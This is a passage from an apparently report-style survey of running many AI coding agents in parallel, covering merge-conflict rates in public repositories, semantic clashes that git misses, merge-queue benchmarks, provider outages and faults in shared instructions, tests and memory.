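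Whether parallel agents help also depends on the project. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), agents built whole repositories, either alone or as a team in which a main agent directed several subagents. On a project called delta, the team passed 18 of 20 hidden tests of how the program handled merge conflicts, while the single agent passed 5. On another, called solar, the team passed 46% of the tests for one set of features, while the single agent passed 66%. One subagent, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, called another's module with an input the module did not accept, which broke 34 tests until a third subagent fixed the call. *TeamBench* (2026) reports more generally that teams help on tasks where a single agent struggles and do harm where it already performs well.

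### When git reports no conflict

Even with separate workspaces, some clashes appear only after the merge. In one of the original tasks, two agents agreed that the program should correct an image's rotation before cropping it. Git merged their changes without a conflict, but the result lacked the rotation step. In one arrangement that CooperBench tested with a lead, 22 of 50 tasks failed although the changes had merged cleanly, often because both agents had rewritten the same helper function differently. This arrangement included a tool that checked for merge conflicts as the agents worked, but it could not catch these failures because there was no textual conflict.

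*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example in which neither agent makes a mistake. A program reads prices from a database. One agent makes it faster by keeping recent prices in memory, and changes the existing update function to clear the old price from memory. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database. Each change works alone, but after the merge, a bulk update leaves the old prices in memory and the program keeps returning them.

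To isolate this kind of failure, Xia and colleagues took 12 helper functions from Django, a widely used web framework. A script renamed a helper, gave it an extra required input or changed the type of its result. Separately, GPT-5.5 wrote code that used the helper, without seeing the change. The researchers counted a failure as interference only if a test passed with either change alone but failed with both. This happened in 105 of 108 runs, although git reported no conflict.

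This high failure rate is unsurprising, because an agent cannot use a new name it has never seen. Giving the agent a short description of the other change prevented the failure in 89 of 108 runs. In a simpler version of the experiment, a message of about 130 tokens (roughly 100 words) reduced the number of broken tests by 98%.

These descriptions were accurate and complete because the researchers generated them from a finished change. An agent working in parallel can usually report only a plan, which may change. In Muku's experiment with the invoice field, the second agent succeeded when a planner specified the new field and merged that change first. The surest way to prevent this kind of clash is therefore to finish the shared change before other agents start work that depends on it, though this gives up some of the parallelism.

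### Choosing what to merge

A person running many agents has to decide which finished pull requests to merge and in what order. In *BulkPR-Bench*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could take over that job. They wrote 581 pull requests for 18 real repositories, 32 or 33 for each, so that some conflict, some depend on others, some work only as a group and some should never be merged. The researchers ran the related changes in every combination to confirm how they behaved.

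In the main experiment, an agent saw up to 32 pull requests at once and could merge, reject or postpone each one. The project's public tests blocked any merge that failed them. The researchers then compared the merged pull requests with the full list of relations, including some that only hidden tests could reveal.

Two changes can pass the public tests, both separately and together, and still break behaviour that those tests don't cover. The public tests missed between 12% and 42% of the relations, depending on the repository. Testing pull requests one at a time can also exclude changes that work together. If three changes work only as a set, each fails alone, and a rule that merges only what passes will reject all three.

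The main score is an average over groups of related pull requests. A group's score is the share of its safely mergeable changes that the agent delivered, or zero if the agent merged an unsafe combination. If every change in a group should be rejected, the group counts as correct when the agent merges none of them, so an agent that does nothing scores 19%. A stricter score covers the whole queue and falls to zero after a single unsafe merge.

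| | Score by group | Whole-queue score | Queues completed exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.6% | 5.6% | 3 of 54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.0% | 13.0% | 2 of 54 |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.9% | 2.0% | 1 of 54 |
| Best one-at-a-time rule | 53.1% | 0% | 0 of 18 |
| Merging nothing | 19.0% | 0% | 0 of 18 |

The best one-at-a-time rule, which needs no language model, merges every pull request that passes the public tests and retries the rejected ones as the main version changes. Three other models scored below it. Across all six models, only 8 of 324 runs completed a queue exactly, and 226 included at least one unsafe merge. In 27 runs, the model produced a safe, non-empty set of merges.

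For a supervisor, the whole-queue score matters more, since one unsafe merge can break the main version for every agent that starts from it. It is also a harsh standard, because with nearly ten groups per repository, an agent that handled two-thirds of groups correctly would get them all right only about 2% of the time.

The agents' main difficulty seems to have been noticing which changes affected each other. They identified between 35% and 58% of the important relations between changes, depending on the model, but respected at least 98% of those they recorded. When Xiong and colleagues gave them the correct relations, the scores by group rose to between 77.5% and 99.1%. The researchers caution that this result does not isolate a single cause. Still, a supervisor who assigned the tasks may know some of these relations and could write them down for the agent that manages the queue.

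### Assigning the work in advance

Most of the experiments so far gave agents separate copies of the code, but *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) studied teams working on the same files. The researchers gave one to five agents, all running the same model, 20 small programming subtasks, such as the functions of a mathematics library. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. In one experiment the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, and in the other the agents chose their own.

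Even a perfectly coordinated team is limited by subtasks that must wait for others. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, gives the greatest possible speedup for s workers as

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

where p is the share of the work that can run in parallel. Five agents can finish at most 3.6 times as fast as one if p is 0.9, and only 1.2 times as fast if p is 0.2. The experiments included tasks at both levels and some in between.

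The median speedup over all runs was 1.36 when work was assigned in advance and 0.88 when agents chose their own work, so the typical self-organising team was slower than one agent. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 with assigned work to 19 with self-organising teams. Self-organising agents wrote to the same file at the same time and silently lost changes, replaced files that a teammate had finished, and started subtasks before the ones they depended on. They also sent more messages and spent more rounds without completing anything.

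Separate workspaces would have prevented the silent overwriting, but two agents could still have done the same subtask or started one too early. Assigning the work prevented all of these problems. However, the researchers had designed the tasks and already knew every dependency, which a supervisor would have to work out first, and the speedup excludes planning time. Dividing work also costs more when the work is mostly sequential. On those tasks, the teams with assigned work used 5.8 times as many tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge) as a single agent, on average, for a speedup of 1.13.

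Letting agents choose their own work did reduce the delays caused by slow agents, because faster agents could pick up unfinished subtasks. A slow agent held up its teammates by a median of 1.4 seconds per round, compared with 2.6 seconds when agents did not choose their own work.

Agents with separate copies of the code may still compete for other resources. In one experiment in *Worse Together* (2026), four agents, each working for a different user, try to get a bug fix merged before a deadline. They share one or two test machines, and there is not enough time for every fix. Claude Opus 5 agents that coordinated through comments delivered 81% of the value of the best possible plan. One coordinator in charge of all the fixes delivered 92%, mainly because it tested the most valuable ones first. The team reached 97% when every agent knew the release manager's priorities and a lead announced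 at the start which fix to drop. Opus 5 agents that knew the priorities did about as well without a lead. A supervisor can give the same list of priorities to any number of agents, so this is among the forms of coordination that take the least effort to provide.

### From overlapping tasks to ordinary work

The researchers deliberately made most of these tasks overlap, and some filtered out the easy cases. For example, *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* excludes any contradictory pair whose separate reference solutions still work after an ordinary merge. This selection partly explains the high failure rates. Such tasks can show how clashes arise and which of two arrangements handles them better, but not how often clashes happen in ordinary work.

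Xia and colleagues also tried tasks that nobody had designed to clash. They found 417 pairs of real Django pull requests that changed at least one of the same files, and had a coding model do each task separately. In 834 runs, only one test failed because of the combination. Their first count was much higher because they had tested each change alone against only its own tests, but the combined code against both tasks' tests. A change that broke the other task's tests by itself therefore looked like interference. Nearly all of the apparent interference disappeared when they ran the same tests every time.

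The rate for ordinary work is probably between one in 834 and one in two. Selection also affected the one-in-834 figure, this time by favoring compatible changes. Pairs qualified only if the developers' original changes merged without a textual conflict, and in a representative batch about 36% of candidates did not. Both changes had also been through review, where developers may have already made them compatible.

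Developers also affect the rate through the tasks they choose. Most of the developers Long and colleagues interviewed divided the work so that agents would not touch each other's output, which the pairs in these benchmarks could not do. But ordinary tasks are often much larger than 52 lines, and larger changes are more likely to conflict.

A human supervisor could also step in when agents disagree, for example by answering a question that one agent left unanswered. The experiments on paired features did not include a supervisor, so they do not measure R. A supervisor may not help much, because *TeamBench* reports that people paired with agents often slipped into approving work quickly.

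These clash rates imply very different limits on how many agents one person can supervise. In the earlier example, with R at ten minutes, the limit would be 7.5 agents if they never clashed. It would fall to 3.9 if half of all pairs clashed, as happened with the best models on overlapping features, but stay at almost 7.5 if one pair in 834 clashed. Records of real merges are needed to determine where ordinary projects fall between these limits.

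## Merge-conflict rates in public repositories

Git can repeat an old merge as long as both branches still exist, so researchers can merge pull requests from GitHub's history again and count the conflicts. The results give an estimate of q, the chance that two agents' changes conflict, based on ordinary projects instead of tasks designed to overlap.

### How researchers replay a merge

To merge two branches, git finds the last version they share, called the merge base, and compares each branch with it to find the changes on each side. The command `git merge-tree` does this without changing any working files, so a program can run thousands of merges unattended.

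Studies of human developers usually start from merge commits, the entries in a project's history that join two branches. *Can Program Synthesis be Used to Learn Merge Conflict Resolutions?* (2021), for example, repeats each merge from the commit's two parents and records which files conflict. A pull request that nobody merged leaves no merge commit, but GitHub usually keeps its latest version, so researchers can try that merge too.

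Most of the evidence about agents comes from one dataset, which Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) describe in *AIDev*. It contains 932,791 pull requests by five products (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) in 116,211 repositories. For the 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, it also includes commits, reviews and comments. This smaller set contains the 33,596 pull requests that Xu and colleagues examined. Codex opened 21,799 of them and Claude Code only 459.

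Li, Zhang and Hassan (*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, 2025) found these pull requests by searching GitHub for traces that the products leave, such as branch names beginning with "codex/", Devin's user account and a line naming Claude as co-author. The dataset therefore misses agents that left no trace. It also ends on 1 August 2025, so the conflict rates describe agents and working habits that are more than a year old.

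### Conflicts with the main version

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AGENTICFLICT*, tested the 142,652 unmerged AIDev pull requests, both closed and open, for merge conflicts. About a quarter could not be tested, often because the repository or the commits had disappeared. They tried to merge each of the other 107,026 into its base branch, the branch it was proposed for, usually the project's main version. Git reported conflicts in 29,609 (27.67%).

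Half of the conflicting requests had conflicts in no more than two files, but a few had very large conflicts, and the average was 540 lines of conflicting text. Small changes conflicted less often. The conflict rate was about 10% for the smallest tenth of requests, which typically changed two lines, and nearly 30% for requests that changed about 25 lines. It levelled off at 32–33% for larger requests. If size itself is the cause, developers would have to make tasks very small to avoid conflicts this way.

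The 27.67% figure comes from comparing each pull request with the base branch, not with another agent's work, so it does not measure the chance that two parallel agents conflict. The conflicting change on the base branch may have come from a person, and the project may have had only one agent.

The sample is also limited to unmerged requests, which make up only about 15% of the dataset. If none of the merged requests had conflicts, the overall rate would be about 4%. The true rate is probably higher, because developers resolve some conflicts before merging and the merged version no longer shows them. Requests still open were test-merged with the latest base branch, so those that had waited for months had more time to go out of date.

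Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found almost the same conflict rate in repositories that use several agent products (30.8%) as in those that use one (31.2%). If agents from different products interfered with each other, the rate might be higher in repositories that use several. But Russo points out that this is a weak test, because a repository with one product may have just as many agents running at once.

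### Conflicts between two open pull requests

Xu and colleagues measured a quantity much closer to q. In the smaller AIDev set, 79.4% of agent pull requests were open at the same time as another agent pull request in the same repository. In 99.5% of the overlapping pairs, both pull requests came from the same product.

Two pull requests can be open together even if the agents never worked at the same time, because finished work often waits for review. But two agents that worked side by side may not count as overlapping if somebody merged the first request before the second one opened. This could happen often, since Russo found that more than half of the merged agent requests were merged within six minutes. The 79.4% may therefore be too high or too low as a measure of how much agents work in parallel.

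The ten busiest repositories account for 91.4% of all overlapping pairs. To keep them from dominating the results, Xu and colleagues took at most one same-product pair and one cross-product pair per repository. They sampled same-product pairs from 625 repositories and cross-product pairs from all 122 repositories that had one. Of these 747 pairs, 716 could still be replayed.

| | Pairs replayed | Pairs with a conflict | Conflict rate | 95% confidence interval |
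|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same product | 601 | 119 | 19.8% | 16.8–23.2% |
| Different products | 115 | 48 | 41.7% | 33.1–50.9% |

Nearly all overlapping pairs come from one product, so 19.8% is the better guide to a typical project. It is also almost equal to the q of 0.2 assumed in the earlier capacity example, where conflicts lowered one person's limit from 7.5 agents to 5.

The 167 conflicting pairs had conflicts in 1,646 files. In 57.6% of the conflicts that git reported, both sides had edited the same part of a file. In another 26.8%, one side had deleted a file that the other had edited, and in 15.1% both had created a file with the same name but different contents. Deletions are awkward to resolve because the supervisor has to decide whether the file should exist, rather than just choose between two versions of a line. That decision may depend on why the agent deleted the file.

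Source code made up 84.4% of the conflicting files. Only 3.9% were lists of the outside packages a project uses, even though many agents need to update these lists. But a few very large conflicts can dominate a count of files. Counted by pair, 66.5% had a conflict in source code and 19.2% had one in a package list.

### Whether mixing products causes conflicts

Pairs from different products conflicted about twice as often as pairs from the same product, but the two groups came largely from different repositories. A project with several agent products may be busier, or may have more developers who start agents without telling each other, and either could cause more conflicts whatever models the agents run on. The comparison therefore does not establish that running different models makes conflicts more likely, which would be a serious drawback of using diversity to prevent correlated failures.

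Subramanian, Xu and Karthik tested this in October 2026 in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, which compared the 60 repositories that had both a usable same-product pair and a usable cross-product pair. The same-product pair conflicted in 17 repositories (28.3%) and the cross-product pair in 26 (43.3%). Only the cross-product pair conflicted in 15 repositories, and only the same-product pair in 6. If the mix of products made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time.

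Comparing pairs within the same repositories reduced the gap from 22 percentage points to 15. Same-product pairs also conflicted more often in these 60 repositories than in the full sample, which suggests that differences between projects explain part of the original gap.

Some products also have higher conflict rates than others, even in pairs from the same product. Subramanian and colleagues used these same-product rates to calculate the rate expected for cross-product pairs if mixing products had no effect. The expected rate was 37.4%, only about four points below the actual 41.7%.

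The data do not show a penalty for mixing vendors, but sixty repositories are too few to rule one out. Even a real difference might come more from people than from models, since a repository with two products probably often has two developers. A single developer who runs Claude on one task and Codex on another can still keep the tasks separate, so these figures are not a good reason to avoid using different models.

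### Conflicts over files that only one agent edited

In 79 of the 167 conflicting pairs (47%), the two pull requests edited no files in common. This can happen because git compares whole branches, and a branch contains everything that was in the main version when the branch began.

Suppose agent A starts on Monday and edits the settings file. On Wednesday, somebody changes the same lines in the main version. Agent B starts on Thursday and edits only the login page, but its branch includes Wednesday's settings. The merge base for the two branches is Monday's version, and the settings file has changed in both branches since then, so git reports a conflict between A and B. The conflicting edits are actually A's and the one made to the main version on Wednesday.

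Subramanian and colleagues tested this explanation by applying only the agents' own edits to the merge base and merging again. This was possible for 48 of the 79 pairs, and all 48 merged without a conflict. The test was inconclusive for the other 31, mostly because the edits did not fit the merge base.

The 19.8% therefore probably overstates how often two agents' own edits collide. If conflicts without a common file are equally frequent among same-product and cross-product pairs, the rate for same-product pairs falls to about 10%. That would raise the limit in the capacity example from 5 agents to 5.8. The same mechanism may also explain some apparent deletions by one agent, since the files may have been deleted from the main version before that agent started.

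These conflicts still have to be resolved, but counting pairs exaggerates the work, because agent A's outdated branch needs only one repair even if it appears to conflict with five other branches. Not every such conflict comes from a human's change, since another agent may have made Wednesday's edit to the settings. Subramanian and colleagues could not measure how many pull requests already conflicted with the main version, because their data did not include that version as it stood at the time.

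A supervisor that only checked which agents edited the same files would miss nearly half of the conflicts. A trial merge is more reliable, and the median merge took only 0.02 seconds in a larger set of replays by the same researchers. Twenty open branches make 190 pairs, so a computer could usually test them all in well under a minute. Subramanian and colleagues also built a model to predict which pairs would conflict, but they recommend testing every pair when the test is this fast.

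### How much the rate depends on the tasks

An average over repositories can hide large differences between projects. Subramanian and colleagues had file lists for 577,045 overlapping pairs, of which only 7.4% had edited any file in common. The chance that a randomly chosen pair would conflict over a jointly edited file is therefore at most 7.4%, and probably much lower. Most of the pairs come from a few very busy repositories, so this figure may not represent an ordinary project either.

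The researchers also looked at pairs in which both requests had been merged and both had changed the same source file. Of the 5,936 pairs they could replay, 21.1% conflicted. The rate was 5.0% for pairs with one source file in common and 24.0% for those with six or more. It also rose with the number of changed lines, from 10.3% for pairs with up to 1,000 to 34.3% for those with more than 20,000. A supervisor who knows which files two tasks will touch can therefore estimate their risk of conflict better than by using an overall average.

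One way to reduce overlap is to delay a task until the agents working on the same files have finished. Subramanian and colleagues simulated this with the history of 97 repositories. Running one pull request at a time removed all the overlaps, but the series typically took 167% longer. With perfect knowledge of which requests would touch the same files, the series took 33% longer. A model that used only what was known when each request opened removed about 92% of the overlaps, and the series took 65% longer.

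The simulation assumed that delaying a request would not change what the agent wrote or how long it took. It also treated every shared file as something to avoid, although most pairs that edit the same file merge without a conflict. Much of the waiting would therefore not prevent any conflicts, and delays make the most sense for tasks that will rewrite several of the same files.

### What it takes to resolve a conflict

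These records give some idea of how much new code a conflict's resolution needs, but they do not show how many minutes a person spends on it, which is R in the capacity example. For 162 conflicts, Subramanian and colleagues compared the two competing versions of each passage with the project's final code. Among the 1,469 passages they could find, the final code exactly matched the later pull request's version 49.6% of the time and the earlier one's 28.4% of the time. Keeping both versions gave an exact match 12.8% of the time. Some passages fit more than one of these rules, and 76.2% fit at least one.

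About a quarter of the passages needed something other than these simple choices. The other 76.2% should take little typing, but the supervisor still has to know which version to keep, and always taking the later one would have matched the project's choice only half the time. An agent could probably prepare many of these resolutions for a person to approve, but this would save less time than that percentage suggests if the person has to read both changes first.

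### Comparison with human developers

Ogenrwot and Businge cite a study of 2,731 Java projects in which nearly 20% of merges needed manual work. The 19.8% figure for agents measures something different. The Java study counted merges that developers had made, often after many commits on each branch, while Xu and colleagues paired pull requests that were open at the same time, including some that nobody merged.

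Human conflict rates also vary widely with the setting. *Can Program Synthesis be Used to Learn Merge Conflict Resolutions?* reports conflicts in 80.4% of merges at Microsoft Edge, a browser whose developers maintain their own version of a larger project and regularly merge in its changes. Agents would look very well coordinated if compared with that figure.

Textual conflicts occurred in 21.1% of the merged agent pairs that shared a source file. The closest human figure is about 36%, the share of file-sharing Django pairs that Xia and colleagues rejected for textual conflicts. The difference is not good evidence that agents conflict less than people do, because the Django requests all came from a single project and Xia and colleagues did not require them to be open at the same time.

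A fair comparison would replay human and agent requests from the same repositories in the same way. Ogenrwot and Businge plan to add human requests to their dataset. Russo compared humans and agents on several other measures but left out conflicts, arguing that nobody can reconstruct the replay for old human requests. That seems too pessimistic for pairs of requests, since Xu and colleagues could still replay 96% of their agent pairs about a year later, and their method doesn't depend on who wrote the code.

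### Clashes that git does not report

Git compares lines of text and doesn't compile or run the program, so these counts leave out build and semantic conflicts. According to *Combining Example-Based and Rule-Based Program Transformations to Resolve Build Conflicts* (2025), when a renaming causes a build conflict, developers often just update the name. When one branch removed something the other still uses, they often restore it, which undoes part of one agent's work.

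Counting these conflicts would require a working build and a set of tests for every repository, so Xu and colleagues measured only textual conflicts. Tests would still miss some, since Xiong and colleagues found that combinations of changes can pass a project's public tests and still break the project. Xu and colleagues call their rates a conservative lower bound because the rates leave out non-textual conflicts. The rates are not strictly a lower bound on conflicts between two agents, however, because they also include conflicts between one agent and the main version.

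Overlapping edits may introduce bugs even when they merge. *ConE* (2021), a study of six large repositories at Microsoft, found that files edited in several pull requests at once were more likely to introduce bugs. The overlap may not be the cause, since frequently edited files may be more error-prone anyway. Microsoft's tool for warning developers about overlapping edits assessed 26,000 pull requests and issued 775 recommendations, 71% of which developers rated useful.

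Git also does not detect when two agents have done the same job. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, 2026) read 600 rejected agent pull requests and looked for the main reason for each rejection. In 142 cases, or 24%, another pull request already contained the work. Some of these duplicates may have been deliberate, since a developer may ask for several attempts, keep one and close the rest.

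Duplicate requests often edit different files. Subramanian and colleagues found 6,945 pairs of agent requests with nearly identical titles, and 79.6% of the pairs had no edited files in common. If the titles describe the tasks accurately, git would usually merge both requests without a conflict, and the project would end up with two versions of the same feature unless a reviewer noticed.

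## Observed faults that reach many agents at once

Merge records show how often agents' edits conflict, but not how often agents fail together. The experiments on joint failure gave every agent the same task. If agents with different tasks fail together more often than they would by chance, the cause is probably something they share, such as a weakness in the base model, the provider's service, the instructions, the tests or a common memory.

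A shared fault may stop every agent or let them all carry on producing bad work. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) catalogues faults in the software that connects applications to language models. It classes failures as loud if they raise an error and silent if the system reports success anyway.

### The same mistake in task after task

No published study appears to have tested directly for shared faults by running several agents side by side on different tasks and recording when and why each one failed. The closest evidence comes from one agent working through a series of tasks.

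In *DeepEdu-F* (2026), Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues gave an agent 500 finance tasks in sequence. The agent ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and kept a "playbook" of written lessons from earlier tasks. It failed 142 times. The researchers converted the description and diagnosis of each failure into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. They counted two failures as related if the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeded 0.8. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and lower for less similar texts.

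By this measure, 115 of the 142 failures (81%) resembled at least one later failure, 73 resembled at least five and 17 resembled at least twenty.

The 81% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average failure had about 70 later ones it could match. If any two descriptions had slightly less than a 4% chance of passing the threshold by coincidence, 81% of failures would have a later match. Some coincidental matches are likely, since all the tasks were about finance. But coincidence at that rate would almost never give a failure twenty later matches, so at least some kinds of mistake probably recurred many times.

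Mistakes that recur over time are only indirect evidence of how agents fail when they run at the same time. A weakness in the model makes two agents fail at once only if both have tasks that expose it, and on a software project they may not. Twenty similar mistakes spread over a month are no harder for a supervisor to handle than twenty unrelated ones, and may be easier because the supervisor already knows the fix. Running some agents on a different model would help only with weaknesses specific to the first model, and separate workspaces would not help at all.

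### Outages and rate limits

When a provider's service goes down, every agent that depends on it stops. In *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) collected the outages that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI reported on their status pages up to August 2024. The table shows how often an outage of one service fell on the same day as an outage of another. The last column, calculated from their counts, gives the second service's outage rate over all recorded days.

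| Service with an outage | Second service | Days when both had one | Second service's overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI API | 31 of 63 (49%) | 7% |
| Claude | Anthropic API | 24 of 29 (83%) | 6% |
| Claude | ChatGPT | 7 of 29 (24%) | 11% |
| Anthropic API | OpenAI API | 1 of 25 (4%) | 7% |

Outages of services run by the same company clearly coincided. Between companies, the pattern is inconsistent and the counts are small. Chu and colleagues conclude that outages at different companies were not correlated, and that one provider can serve as a backup for another.

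That advice worked less well on 3 September 2026. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, OpenAI reported errors across ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex from 14:58 to 16:55 UTC, and Anthropic reported errors on many Claude models from 13:26 to 16:16. The two incidents overlapped for 78 minutes. Over the previous 90 days, ChatGPT had been available 99.64% of the time and Anthropic's chat site 99.4%. If their outages were independent, two services with those rates would be down together for about three minutes in 90 days, on average.

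This comparison exaggerates the dependence, because many requests may still succeed during an incident. The day also made the news because several services failed at once. Some news reports attributed the failures to a Microsoft data-centre region, but Notebookcheck found no official confirmation. A developer who pays for two providers usually can't tell whether both rely on the same infrastructure.

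Whether switching models helps during an outage depends on where the fault lies. On 23 November 2026, errors affected Anthropic's Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and other models for over an hour, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), so switching from one Claude model to another would not have helped. Switching to a different product doesn't always help either. In August, agents in the code editor Cursor failed intermittently for about three hours because of a fault at Anthropic, according to a copy of Cursor's notice in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 5* (2026). Cursor users could probably have avoided those failures by choosing another company's model.

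Some outages start outside the model, in a service that agents depend on. outages.live's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that Codex had trouble reviewing and merging pull requests on 25 November because of a disruption at GitHub. Any other agent that needed the same GitHub functions could have had the same trouble.

In the common-shock model, an outage is close to the favourable case where one repair works for every agent, and the provider makes that repair. The supervisor may still have to restart each agent and check what it had finished, but the larger loss is usually working time. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI's customers could not start new runs of its Workspace Agents for 9 hours and 42 minutes, according to APIStatus.watch's *OpenAI outage* (2026).

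The error message can also point to the wrong cause. In an incident report on 2 June 2026, OpenAI (2026) explains that its servers wrongly rejected Codex requests with code 429, which normally means a customer has sent too many requests. A supervisor running ten agents might reasonably have shut some of them down, which would not have fixed the fault.

Whether agents exceed a rate limit depends on how many are running. Pandey and Singh ran 100 agents against a simulated provider that failed briefly. All the agents retried after the same fixed interval, so they exceeded the rate limit together each time, and 25% of requests never succeeded. The brief failure was a common cause, but the simultaneous retries turned it into interference, since a single agent would probably have recovered on its second attempt. Changing the shared retry code to wait longer after each failure and add a random delay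 fixes the problem for every agent. Separate workspaces don't help if the agents use the same account.

Sending some requests to a second provider would also relieve the limit, but switching in the middle of a task can lose the conversation's context. *ContinuityBench* (2026) points out that existing gateways, the programs that route requests between providers, forward only the current request when one provider fails. If the first provider held the only copy of the conversation, the backup model receives only that request, and the supervisor might have to explain the task again to every agent. Agents that store their own history and resend it avoid this problem.

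Outages that users notice seem to be getting more common. Ookla, which runs the outage-reporting site Downdetector, counted days on which a service received more than ten times its usual number of complaints. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that the total across four AI services rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and that Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. None of these sources records how many of one person's agents stopped at the same time.

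### Services that get worse without stopping

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) studied 156 serious incidents in Microsoft's model-serving systems and found that automatic monitoring had detected about 74% of them. Faults that only make answers worse are especially hard to detect.

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's responses between August and early September 2025. According to company notices quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025), one bug affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and another affected some Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 requests from 26 August to 5 September.

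At first the problems looked like normal variation. A routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*. The number of agents this would affect depends on how the bad requests were distributed. If they all went to the same agents, about one agent in six would be affected. If each request carried an independent 16% risk, an agent that made 20 requests would have a 97% chance of at least one bad response. A bug like this resembles the earlier example of good and bad conditions more than a common shock.

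Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes in Claude Code. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, and it reversed this on 7 April. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made agents forget their earlier reasoning, which it fixed on 10 April. On 16 April it added an instruction to write less, which it removed four days later.

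The memory bug was particularly bad for people supervising many agents, whose sessions are more likely to sit idle for long periods. Anthropic had meant the software to delete old reasoning once, when somebody resumed a session that had been idle for over an hour, but it did so again on every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. In the earlier example of eight agents stopping together, the last one waited 70 minutes, long enough to trigger this bug. An overloaded supervisor could therefore have returned to agents that needed even more attention.

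Supervisors had little information about the faults. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) reports that users assumed the problem was on their end. Anthropic could not reproduce the faults at first, and needed more than a week to confirm the cause of the memory bug.

Switching between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 would not have avoided any of the three changes. Switching to another company's coding tool would have, even with the same models, because Anthropic's API was unaffected. Separate workspaces would not have helped, because the same faulty program would have been running in each one.

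Running agents from a second provider may also help by giving the supervisor a comparison. If only the Claude agents get worse, the project's code is a less likely cause. Anthropic's fixes reached everyone at once, but they did not correct code that agents had already written. Nobody has published how many agents' tasks failed during either episode.

### Shared instructions

One sentence in a system prompt, the standing text that a product gives its model, can affect many agents. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited agents to 25 words between actions and normally 100 words in a final response. Several weeks of internal tests had found no harm. A broader set later included one test on which both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower, and Anthropic removed the instruction. A supervisor with a handful of agents would probably not notice such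 a small drop.

The supervisor is responsible for finding mistakes in a project's instruction file. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), named after a common filename for such instructions, tested four coding agents with and without these files. With the files, the agents generally followed the instructions, ran more tests and explored more of the code. They also took more steps and cost more, but did not solve significantly more tasks. Developer-written files helped slightly and model-written files hurt slightly, but neither difference was significant.

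Agents will therefore probably also follow a false statement in the file, as in the UTC example, and keep working. A different model would probably do the same unless it checked the statement against the code.

Correcting AGENTS.md takes a single edit, but the edit may not reach agents that are already running. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) describes AGENTS.md as a file that agents load at the start of a session. Separate workspaces make this worse, because each branch keeps its own copy until somebody updates it. The supervisor may have to correct every workspace, restart every session and inspect what each agent wrote.

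The same study compares giving agents no file, giving them the whole file on every turn, and letting them look up pages by topic. Looking up pages might limit the damage from a false statement, since only agents that opened the page would see it. However, neither study was designed to compare accurate files with inaccurate ones. No published work estimates how often one mistake in a file misleads several agents at once.

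### Shared tests and shared memory

A faulty test that rejects correct work blocks every agent that has to pass it. The problem is visible, and correcting the test frees them all, although some may already have changed good code to satisfy it. A fault in shared code can have the same effect, as when sixteen agents on one project got stuck on a single bug. Giving each agent a separate workspace would not help, because every copy would contain the same fault.

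If a test accepts wrong work, the agents carry on. Anthropic's memory bug passed unit tests, end-to-end tests and several human and automated reviews. A test like this also takes only one repair, but the supervisor then has to recheck all the work that passed it.

A different model may help as a reviewer. When Anthropic later ran its review tool on the faulty changes and gave it the relevant code repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is one bug, and Opus 4.7 is a newer model, so it may have succeeded because it is more capable rather than because it misses different bugs. Published data do not show how often a faulty test misleads several agents in the same period.

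Shared memory is the clearest case in which isolation works. In another of Pandey and Singh's tests, a gateway stored the histories of all conversations together so it could pass them to a backup model. With 5 sessions running at once, nearly all conversations stayed intact after the switch. With 100, only about 28% did, because the backup model received fragments of other conversations. Every request still returned a success status. A different model would have received the same mixed-up history, but giving each conversation its own copy fixed the problem for every conversation. A developer who tested the system with only a few agents might never have seen the problem.

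Memory can also deteriorate without such a mix-up. Nguyen and colleagues let an agent add lessons to its playbook over 1,000 financial labelling tasks, but not correct or delete them. Accuracy on separate validation tasks peaked at 57% after 150 steps, then fell to 7% as the playbook grew to 919 entries. By the end, 72% of responses contained no usable answer, up from 18% when accuracy peaked.

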